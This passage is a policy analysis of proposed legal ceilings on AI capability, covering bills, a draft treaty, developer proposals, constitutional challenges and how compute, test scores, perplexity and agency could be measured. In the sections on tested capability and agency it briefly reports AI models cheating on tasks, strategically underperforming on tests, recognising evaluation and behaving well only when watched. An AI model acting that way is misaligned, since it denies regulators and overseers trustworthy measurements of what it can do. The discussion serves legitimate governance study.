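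A system with any one of these traits would be illegal. No person could develop, possess, fund or deploy it, even for internal use. The bill would therefore cover a model that a company keeps in its own laboratory, which the EU AI Act may not cover. Some developers publish their models' trained parameters, known as open weights, so that anyone can download and run them. If such a model had a listed trait, a student with a copy on a university computer could also be breaking the law, because the bill bans possession.

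Reason argues that the bill would outlaw AI already in use, relying mainly on the sponsors' own statements. Their September release claimed that AI models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the bill's list. Reason also cites a November estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Reason concedes that people could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that applying the word "automate" doesn't require that judgment.

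This wording comes from a press release, not a statute, and is open to interpretation. To "automate the process" of AI research might mean to carry out the whole process, from choosing an idea to training the finished model, and not just to write some of the code. On that reading, many current models would be lawful. But the phrase also includes "greatly accelerate" as an alternative to "automate", so a system that speeds up human researchers enough would still be covered. The deception trait could be even broader, because almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie if asked.

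The sponsors seem to have intended this reach. Casar said that the bill "would immediately halt" dangerous capabilities beyond superintelligence itself, including AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. He also said that it would not pause all AI systems, and it would indeed spare small models that have none of the traits. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep an offending model after altering it. It is unclear how well developers can remove a capability without damaging the rest of the model.

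The text Reason quotes probably does cover some of the best current models, as Reason claims. The bill's name suggests a limit above today's AI, but its list of traits puts the limit at or below the present frontier. Legislators may want such a limit, but they should know that they are voting for it. The limit would also make the pause largely redundant, because a developer can't wait for permission to continue with a model that it is already a crime to possess.

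Reason's broader complaint is that the bill punishes systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This objection is weaker, because the law already bans possession of some dangerous things, such as biological weapons, before anyone gets hurt. Whether a model is dangerous enough to justify the same treatment depends on which listed trait it has. The case is easy to make for a system that helps design a biological weapon, but much harder for one that can deceive.

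Casar now also wants a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which he has suggested might attract some Republicans. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, but according to Reason, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. A skinny bill would have to specify how much an AI system may contribute to building its successor. AI companies already use their models to write code, so a rule against any contribution would ban ordinary practice. If the bill banned only fully automatic self-improvement, companies could easily avoid it by having one person approve each step.

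### A treaty that caps computing and research

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 avoids most of these problems of definition. It would bind states, which would have to impose its rules on companies and researchers in their territory. Besides the cap of 10^24 operations on a training run, it has a separate cap of 10^23 on post-training, the further training of an existing model to improve its skills or behaviour.

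Without the second cap, a developer could start from a model that someone built before the treaty and keep improving it. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, is already above the first cap. By the usual formula, 10^23 operations would allow a developer to give it further training on about 450 billion tokens:

10^23 ÷ (6 × 37 × 10^9) ≈ 4.5 × 10^11 tokens

The cap allows further training equal to about 3 per cent of the model's original training. That is enough to adapt a model to new tasks, and possibly enough to make it noticeably more capable, so the cap slows this way of improving models but does not prevent it.

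Scher and colleagues would prefer to cap capability, since it is the source of the danger. But nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do, or which level of capability is the highest safe one, so they propose capping compute instead. These caps have to be low to leave room for error, so they will also forbid many harmless models.

The caps also become less effective as training methods improve. If algorithmic efficiency (the capability that a given amount of compute yields) doubled every year, a run of 10^24 operations five years from now would match a run of 3.2 × 10^25 operations today, more than three times the threshold for the American pause. The treaty would therefore also limit research, including work on more efficient training methods. This is perhaps its most drastic provision, because it restricts what scientists may investigate as well as what companies may build.

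The treaty's title refers to the "premature" creation of superintelligence, so Scher and colleagues intend a halt that could one day end, unlike the permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill. But ending the halt depends on solving an open scientific problem, so it could last for decades.

### A freeze on data centres

Six months before the superintelligence bill, Sanders had tried to limit data centres, which all large models need. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. It would also stop upgrades to existing AI data centres and restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections.

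Inspectors could enforce a freeze on data centre construction quite easily, because a data centre is a large building with a large electricity supply. However, a freeze would limit capability only very indirectly, because it would hold back the country's total computing power without limiting how much of it a company uses for one model.

Existing centres can already support very large training runs. Suppose a centre has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, a reasonable figure for a leading chip of 2024. Together they would perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second, reaching 10^25, the level at which the superintelligence bill's pause begins, in about three days and 10^26 in a month. A freeze would constrain developers gradually, as they ran out of capacity for ever larger runs and had to choose between training new models and serving customers.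 American companies could also build abroad, which is presumably one reason for the export controls.

The freeze would end when Congress passed a safety law that it judged suitable. The bill works mainly as a bargaining device. Delay would hurt the companies that otherwise have the most to gain from it, which would give them a reason to support some form of regulation.

### The developers' proposals

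OpenAI and Anthropic both reject a permanent ban. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) proposes "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. It calls for developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. To pass the first, they would mainly have to show that they can monitor what their models do.

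The post gives no number for any limit or threshold, and names no authority to enforce them. It calls for "shared standards" among developers and accepts that interpreting them will take some judgment. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the proposal a "high-level idea" and wrote that "the details will matter a lot". OpenAI's 2023 post on the subject said less about the limit but was more specific about enforcement. It suggested an international authority, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites, with power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment above a certain level.

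A limit relative to human ability also needs a fixed definition of that ability. OpenAI says that the limits can rise as human capabilities grow. Suppose an AI system may do at most twice as much research in a day as a human expert. If experts doubled their output by using AI assistants, the limit would double too, even though no one had become better at understanding or controlling AI. A limit based on what people can do without AI would avoid this, but it would ignore real gains in their ability to supervise AI with the help of other AI systems.

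*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law built on five principles. The first three would require developers to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with employee-like access. The other two would slow development through a speed limit against "full recursive self-improvement" and a more general control on the pace of frontier AI. Amodei calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely.

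The first three principles would add duties without limiting capability, although auditors and evaluators could help enforce a limit. The limits are the conditional gates and the wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successor. The first precursor trait in the Sanders–Casar bill would make it a crime even to possess a model that greatly accelerates AI research, whereas Amodei's rule would let the developer use such a model for that research after three months at most.

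The waiting period depends on what "much more capable" means. If a law defined this as a gain of ten points on some test, a developer could train two models in succession, each five points better than the last, and never have to wait. Legislators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period. They would still need an agreed test, which both companies leave largely open, although OpenAI suggests perplexity together with other evaluations.

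### The proposals by legal form

Most of the proposals here combine several of the five forms. Only the 2025 evaluation bill has a main threshold that is purely a trigger.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Who would apply the test | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, bans | Superintelligence and systems with a precursor trait | New federal department and the courts | Outright ban |
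| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, pause | Development above 10^25 operations until rules exist | New federal department | Temporary fixed cap, followed by a conditional gate |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Systems that threaten human authorities | Courts, at least for the offences | Outright ban |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 operations, post-training above 10^23, some research | Authorities under the treaty | Fixed cap, with approval required from 10^22; limits on research |
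| Data-centre moratorium | New data centres until a safety law passes | Congress | Temporary fixed cap on an input |
| OpenAI's proposal | Progress past successive thresholds, and superiority over people | Not settled | Conditional gate, plus a cap that moves |
| Amodei's outline | Models whose safety lags behind; early use of new models to build successors | Regulators | Conditional gate and rate limit, plus trigger duties |
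| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 | Deployment by developers that don't take part, above 10^26 operations | Department of Energy | Trigger threshold |

### Vagueness

Under the United States Constitution, a criminal law must give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids and must not leave police and prosecutors to decide that for themselves. Courts strike down laws that fail this test. A statute that threatens 20 years in prison for building something that exceeds "human cognitive performance" across "most domains" is clearly open to challenge on these grounds.

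The most useful precedent is *Johnson v. United States* (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened prison sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes that carried a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine a typical version of the earlier crime and estimate its risk, without looking at what the defendant had actually done. The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence has a similar weakness if it stands alone, because a jury would have to estimate whether a trait might contribute to a technology that doesn't exist. The problem shrinks if the six traits are a complete list, because the jury would only have to decide whether the system has one of them.

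The Court also said in *Johnson* that it did not generally object to laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. This helps the sponsors, because evaluators can test an actual system for its ability to hack computers or assist with weapons, and a jury can hear the results. Juries already apply similar standards when they decide whether a driver was reckless or a price was unreasonable.

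*Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) supports two further replies to the vagueness objection. The Court tolerated more vagueness in rules for businesses because companies can study the law and ask the regulator what it means, as AI developers could ask the new department. The Court also noted that a law is less likely to trap innocent people if it requires a guilty state of mind. The recklessness standard, which Reason criticises for reaching too many people, would therefore make the bill easier to defend against a charge of vagueness than a law that punished every violation. But the Court tolerates less vagueness when the penalty is criminal, and the bill carries a long sentence of 20 years.

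The ban on superintelligence and the broader traits seem vulnerable, while the pause is fairly safe because it sets a numerical limit of 10^25 operations, though the law would have to state which operations count. Congress could reduce the risk by attaching prison terms only to clear violations, such as training above the limit or disobeying an order from the department. Uncertain questions of capability could go to the department first, so that a company would know how the law applied to it before anyone faced trial.

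A British court, by contrast, cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. It can interpret an unclear offence narrowly, or declare the law incompatible with human rights and leave Parliament to respond. An imprecise definition therefore puts Sobel's bill at less risk in court, though prosecutors would still have to convince a jury.

### Free speech and code

Developers could also argue that a capability ceiling violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They could cite *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges reasoned that the government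 was regulating what the program did, not what it expressed.

That distinction favours most ceilings. A trained model consists of billions of numbers that no person can read as an argument, and the government is concerned with what the model can do. Courts usually uphold a law of this kind if it serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. A cap on operations fits this test well because it applies equally to a model that writes poetry and one that writes malware. A freeze on data centres has even less to do with speech.

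Bans based on traits are more open to a First Amendment challenge. A ban on systems that can give "uplift" to weapon design concerns information the system would provide, and a ban on systems that can deceive humans concerns what they would say. The government could answer that it is banning the tool, not a particular message. For weapons, it would also have a very strong interest to weigh against the burden on speech. For deception in general, it would have a harder case, because the Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment protects many false statements.

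Limits on research face the greatest difficulty because publishing a paper on a more efficient training method is plainly communicating ideas, and American courts are especially hostile to rules that stop publication in advance. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily blocked a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so it never obtained a lasting precedent. A treaty would not solve the problem, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement cannot free the government from constitutional limits. If the United States joined the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, it could probably enforce the caps on computing but might have to limit the research rules to large experiments or government-funded work.

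## Measuring what a ceiling would limit

A capability ceiling needs a quantity that a regulator can measure and that rises as AI systems become more capable. Lawmakers, researchers and AI companies have suggested four: training compute, results on capability tests, perplexity and agency. Training compute is probably the best basis, because a developer can calculate it before building anything. But the same amount of compute produces more capable systems each year, so a fixed cap can delay a dangerous system without ruling one out. The other three measures are closer to what legislators care about, but much harder to turn into a number that a court could use.

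### What a cap on compute would catch

By June 2025, the research institute Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, the level at which the Sanders–Casar pause would begin. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023, used about twice that many. Training at roughly GPT-4's scale had gone from exceptional to common in a little over two years.

Many of these figures are rough. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models exceeded the threshold, because their developers had published too little or the estimates were too close to it. When a company discloses neither a model's size nor its training data, Epoch often infers the compute from test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 operations when the true figure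 was 1.0 × 10^24. Outside estimates with errors that large can't be used to enforce a cap, so a regulator would need the developer's own records.

More compute also doesn't always mean a better model. OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, such as coding, but probably used less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch's rough estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25 operations. A cap on training compute just below that figure would have blocked GPT-4.5 but probably allowed GPT-5.

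The explanation is how developers divide their compute between pre-training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and post-training, which then refines its skills and behaviour. Until recently, most language models used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to train models to reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques can cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance by roughly a factor of ten, though the factor varies with the test used. In its example, a company that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million and $2 million.

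This saving is partly a one-off. A well-drafted cap would also count the operations used in post-training. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could multiply post-training compute by ten every four months. Starting from 1 per cent of the pre-training total, two such increases would make it as large as pre-training, and developers taking this route would soon reach the cap. Epoch therefore expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6.

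### Capability that a training cap misses

Other methods add little or nothing to the training total. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work in which Pistillo and Villalobos identify four ways to get frontier capabilities while staying below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model into a larger one, or let a finished model do more computing each time someone uses it.

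Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute that went into pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A law could cover fine-tuning, reuse and expansion by counting compute cumulatively, so that a new model's total includes the operations used to train every model it builds on. That would require reliable records of which models each new one was built from, and those may not exist for models that people download and alter.

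Cumulative counting does not cover inference, the computing done when a model runs. A model that works on a problem a hundred times longer uses roughly a hundred times as many operations, none of which are training. It can also attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. None of the compute thresholds that *Beyond Training* reviews attaches a duty to inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that any measure of performance should include inference, because developers can substitute inference compute for training compute and vice versa.

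Such a measure would be hard to write into a ceiling. A developer knows how many operations it used in training, but its customers decide how long the model works on their problems. A limit on operations per task would need a definition of a task, and a user could divide one large job among a thousand copies of the model. The capacity for this kind of scaling is also growing fast. Epoch AI estimates in a November 2026 item in *Our latest work* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity by a conventional measure grew 2.6 times.

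Developers could also get around a cap through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger model's outputs. The smaller model can inherit much of the larger one's ability with far less compute. Suppose the cap is 10^25 operations, the large model took 9 × 10^24 and the small one takes 2 × 10^24. Each is lawful, but together they exceed the cap. Epoch AI asks whether a model trained on text that a larger model wrote should carry the larger model's compute as well. A strict rule would count it, but could then catch thousands of small models that learned a little from one large one. Because distillation requires an existing large model, under a ceiling it would mainly spread capabilities from models that predate the law or come from countries outside it.

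### How quickly a fixed cap loses its force

Even without these routes, better methods let developers get more from each operation. A 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues found that the pre-training compute needed for a given level of capability fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the factor at two to six a year, citing a 2024 study that is probably the same paper.

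More recent estimates are higher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* in 2025. The paper fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each capability level with the least compute, and estimates gains of 16 to 60 times a year. Unlike the threefold figure, this estimate includes post-training. It may be too high, because newer models can do well on a test if their developers trained them on similar material, and because some of them use much more compute at run time.

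*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a more direct check, which looks for models that matched an earlier frontier model with less compute. The reductions ranged from 2 to 400 times, with a median of about ten times a year, but the paper calls this method quite unreliable because the data are so sparse. Epoch AI also thinks the true figure could be ten or more, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions changes certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

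For a legislator, the uncertainty matters almost as much as the erosion. Suppose a law caps training at 10^25 operations, and efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years, a run at the cap will match what this many operations would have achieved at the start:

10^25 × g^t

To hold capability at its original level, the regulator would have to reduce the cap to:

10^25 ÷ g^t

With threefold yearly gains, a lawful run after two years would achieve what 9 × 10^25 operations achieved when the law passed. The regulator would have to cut the cap to about 1.1 × 10^24 to prevent that, which is close to the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Other rates give very different answers:

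| Efficiency gain per year | What a run at the cap matches after two years | Cap needed to hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10^28 | 2.8 × 10^21 |

A leading 2024 chip, performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, would take about 80 days to perform 2.8 × 10^21 operations. If the highest estimate were right and continued to hold, within two years regulators would have to watch for training runs on a single chip. With threefold gains, a run at the reduced cap would still need a thousand such chips for a month, which is much easier to notice.

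A fixed cap on training compute would still slow developers considerably. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. With efficiency also improving threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or 225-fold in two years. A cap at today's largest scale would leave only the efficiency gains, which amount to ninefold over two years. The cap would have less effect if most progress comes from post-training and inference.

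A regulator could preserve more of the cap's effect by lowering it on a schedule. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for an international pause mechanism, recommends that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the limits. Each cut would be politically awkward because it would outlaw training runs that had been legal the year before. With threefold gains, a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would be under the cap when the law passed and at the cap a year later. Commercial pressure would also work against lowering the cap. Epoch AI notes that regulators who use compute thresholds must either handle a growing number of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it is sensible if the threshold only triggers reporting duties, but it would defeat the purpose of a ceiling.

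### Whether a cap would also slow research

Supporters of compute caps can reply that researchers need compute to find better methods, so a cap should slow the erosion too. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this idea against past discoveries. Barnett also co-wrote the draft treaty, so he had reason to hope that caps would work.

He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the operations used in all the experiments in the paper that introduced it. He also estimated the speed of the hardware. He then asked what share of the innovations researchers could still have made under caps of various sizes.

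About half of the 36 could still have been developed under a cap on total operations equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a model from 2019. About half could also have been developed under a rule limiting researchers to eight H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. Nine needed a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways to do mathematically identical calculations, which researchers can check without training a whole model. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations to develop, and the draft treaty would allow 25,000 times as many in a single training run.

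Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He thinks his method, if anything, overstates their effect, because researchers with less compute would use it more carefully. His caps are also a stricter kind of limit than most proposed ceilings. He imagines a limit on all the compute a researcher uses over a period, whereas a ceiling of 10^25 operations per training run would let a company run any number of smaller experiments.

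Compute may matter more than this. Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work to confirm that an idea holds up in large models. He also had no data on the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and didn't examine post-training. Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users. A company wouldn't use that much compute on experiments unless it found them useful, although it might manage with far fewer.

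The compute used to develop new innovations is also rising, and it grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year among those that used a meaningful amount. Barnett calculates that if this continues, the median such innovation in 2028 will require 10^24 operations, and a cap on total use at that level might begin to slow research.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports the reply in a different way, by finding that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. For a tiny run of 10^16 operations, efficiency may have grown only about 20-fold over a decade, or 1.35-fold a year. At frontier scale, the paper estimates growth of about 3,360-fold, or 2.25-fold a year. If gains depend on scale in this way, a cap would deny developers the gains that appear only in ever larger runs. But every serious proposal would set its cap many millions of times above 10^16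 operations, where past improvements already bring large gains.

The same study attributes 72 per cent of the gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, the move from an older design to the transformer. A yearly average is therefore a poor guide to the next few years. A capped industry might make little progress for a while and then jump ahead because of one idea that cost little to develop.

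Scher and colleagues respond to the problem by restricting research as well as compute, but even that might miss an important source of progress. Epoch AI suggests that most of the efficiency gains may come from better training data rather than new algorithms. A ban on research into training methods might not stop a company from removing bad text from its data or paying experts to write better examples.

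### Tested capability

If compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, a law could instead limit what a system can be shown to do. But a test result depends on both the model and the test conditions. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player must work out. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9 per cent with another harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context. An 80 per cent legal ceiling would have permitted or banned the same model depending on the harness.

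Scoring rules can matter even more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's figures in June 2026 ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR considered neither figure robust. The upper figure is about 24 times the lower, a difference equal to a year and a half of progress if time horizons doubled every four months.

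Neither way of scoring is plainly wrong. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, so an employer would want to count the attempt as a failure. A safety regulator might worry more about a model that finds ways to cheat. A statute that used time horizons would have to specify how to score cheating, along with the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts and the compute allowed for each attempt.

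Standard tests may also be a poor measure of how well models do ordinary work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own office to six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, the top two on its general capabilities index. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. The most advanced models might therefore already exceed a ceiling defined by puzzles or mathematics, but still be some way below one defined by human performance at work.

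Developers usually choose the test conditions that make their models look best, but if a legal ceiling made high-scoring models illegal, they would prefer a weak harness and a short time limit. A regulator could counter this by using the highest score anyone obtains. Then a model that was lawful on release could become unlawful months later because someone else built a better harness for it, and if the developer had published the weights, nobody could recall the copies.

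A model may also affect its own test results. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) cites experiments in which AI systems strategically underperformed on tests. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, 22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki writes that he expects future models to become better at recognising when someone is testing them. Evaluators can look for signs of deliberate underperformance, but they can't be sure that a low score reflects low ability.

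Timing is another difficulty. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* observes that developers often find out what a model can do only once it exists. By then, the law can only require them to delete it, lock it away or alter it. Periodic tests during training would help, because a developer could stop training when a score came close to the limit. They would work less well for abilities that appear suddenly or emerge only in post-training.

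For these reasons, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* favours compute as the direct trigger for a pause. Tests cover only the dangers that someone has thought of, whereas a compute limit applies before training starts, whatever the danger turns out to be. The proposal would still use tests to adjust the compute limit. Regulators would lower the limit if models just below it began to show a dangerous ability. This seems better than making test scores the ceiling itself, because an unreliable score would lead to a review rather than a criminal trial. However, at least one model would have to acquire the dangerous ability before regulators lowered the limit.

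### Perplexity

OpenAI hopes to avoid both problems by using perplexity, a measure that falls between compute and test scores. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and perplexity is calculated from the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next.

Suppose a passage has three tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4, so the model typically gave the correct token a probability of one in four. Perplexity is the inverse of that probability, here 4. This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A perfect model would have a perplexity of 1.

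Researchers usually report the logarithm, which is also the quantity that pre-training minimises:

log-perplexity = −(ln 1/2 + ln 1/4 + ln 1/8) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.39

In his essay, Pachocki gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. If these are natural logarithms, as is customary, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to more than 45 per cent for the latest models.

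Pachocki argues that this seemingly small improvement accompanied an enormous change in what the models could do. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking answers to open problems in mathematics. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. At 0.69, a model would typically assign the correct token a probability of about one half.

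Perplexity has an advantage over compute as the measure for a ceiling. If a company discovers a better way to pre-train, its model's perplexity falls even though the number of operations stays the same, so a limit on perplexity would not weaken as a compute cap does. It would also apply equally whether people or AI systems had made the discovery. Pachocki thinks that AI could produce an "avalanche" of advances in pre-training as early as 2027, which a limit on compute would not cover.

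Perplexity is also easier to predict than most abilities. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that prediction error falls predictably as training compute grows. A developer can forecast it before a run, watch it during training and stop before the model reaches the limit. But nobody can forecast which abilities will arrive at which score, as Pachocki acknowledges, so a legislator who set the limit at 0.70 would be guessing how dangerous a model with that score is.

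Pachocki lists four weaknesses of the measure. Companies use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It does not reflect advances outside pre-training, such as step-by-step reasoning, even though these can increase capabilities drastically. And no one knows the lowest possible score, because some of what people write is inherently unpredictable. As models approach that floor, smaller improvements will represent larger gains in intelligence. If the floor were 0.60, for example, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error, and a further fall of 0.05 would remove half of what was left.

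Perplexity's most damaging omission for a ceiling is probably post-training. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the published scores show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. A ceiling set only slightly beyond GPT-4's score might well have permitted GPT-5.2. Pre-training has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so perplexity may be more informative about 2026 than about 2024. Lawmakers can't count on that continuing, especially since a perplexity limit would give companies a reason to shift effort back to post-training.

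The problem of comparing companies may be easier to solve. Microsoft has already reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft could make the comparison because OpenAI let it use OpenAI's test text and both companies tokenize text the same way.

Log-perplexity figures can mislead when companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's software divides a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens, and its model has a log-perplexity of 0.8. Another's divides the same text into 200 tokens, and its model scores 1.0. The total error is 200 in both cases, so the models predicted the text equally well even though the first has a better score. According to thezvi, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, therefore suggests measuring error per byte. Scores would then no longer depend on how text is divided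 into tokens, but companies would still need to test their models on the same text.

The choice of text also matters. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, and outsiders can't verify the results, as the Greek outlet Infocom notes. A ceiling would need a text that developers couldn't see in advance and that represented more than programming. The regulator would also need direct access to the models, because a company could, for example, stay within the limit by making its model's stated probabilities less confident. That would worsen the model's perplexity without changing which token it ranked first. Inspectors would have to examine the model as it came out of training.

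Pachocki's essay leaves these details open. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the essay also doesn't specify the safety milestone for crossing a limit. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" but wants to use it alongside other evaluations, which would bring back some of the difficulties of testing. Perplexity would be most useful as a second measure alongside training compute, because it could reveal that a company had found a much better way to pre-train within the cap.

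### Agency

Compute, test scores and perplexity are all proxies for how capable a system is. Boddy and Joseph would instead limit how far an AI agent acts on its own. Under their proposal, a very capable model could in principle remain legal if it answered questions without pursuing aims of its own. The motivation is similar to that behind "Scientist AI", a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for systems that explain the world but do not act in it.

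Boddy and Joseph divide agency into three parts. Preference rigidity is how consistent a system's preferences are across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking a person for guidance. Goal persistence is how hard it keeps pursuing an aim when its first attempts fail. An agent that finds no flights and books a train without checking with the traveller would score fairly high on independence and persistence.

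They propose to measure these traits inside the model, because a deceptive system might behave well whenever someone was watching. As a language model works, each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. Researchers would run the model through scenarios that show more or less of a trait, and train a simple statistical tool, called a probe, to estimate the trait from those numbers. A second probe would find the direction in which to shift the numbers to strengthen or weaken the trait:

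new internal state = old internal state + α × direction

α sets the size of the shift. Software would adjust it until the first probe's reading matched a target between −1 and 1. Boddy and Joseph call the result an "agency slider" and compare it to a volume control. A regulator could set different levels for different uses, such as low independence for agents that run a power grid and more for research assistants. It could also set an absolute maximum for every system.

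The design borrows from Chen and colleagues (2024), who used probes to read and change a chatbot's internal estimate of a user's age, gender, education and social status. Agency may be harder to isolate than a fact about one person, such as age, because goal persistence shows up over a long series of actions and depends partly on skill. An agent may give up because it lacks persistence or because it can't find another approach. If a probe can't distinguish the two, the limit becomes a rough capability ceiling after all.

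The unit of measurement also needs work before a statute could use it. Boddy and Joseph would define a shift of one unit by how much a probe's scores vary across a set of calibration scenarios, so a different set could give the same system a different level. Legislators would also have to decide whether to limit each trait separately or combine them into one score.

A slider acts while the model is running and leaves the trained parameters unchanged, so anyone who held those parameters could switch it off. Such a limit would be of little use for open-weight models, or for a company that removed it in its own laboratory. Ordinary software could also supply some of the missing agency by restarting a passive model every few seconds with the same goal and a record of what it had tried. A regulator would have to measure the whole arrangement, including the software and any other agents involved,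 but the probes measure only the model. Boddy and Joseph have not tested the sliders on any agent, and acknowledge that the approach still needs validation across different kinds of systems.

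## Verification and penalties

To enforce a limit on training compute, a regulator has to know where large collections of AI chips are and what they are being used for. The main proposals would have inspectors follow chips from the factory, record who holds them, gather large clusters in monitored data centres and check the work the chips do. Insiders could report what the inspectors missed. Companies and governments already do parts of this for other purposes, such as billing and export control, but nobody has combined them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on compute figures reported by developers, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them.

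### Tracking production

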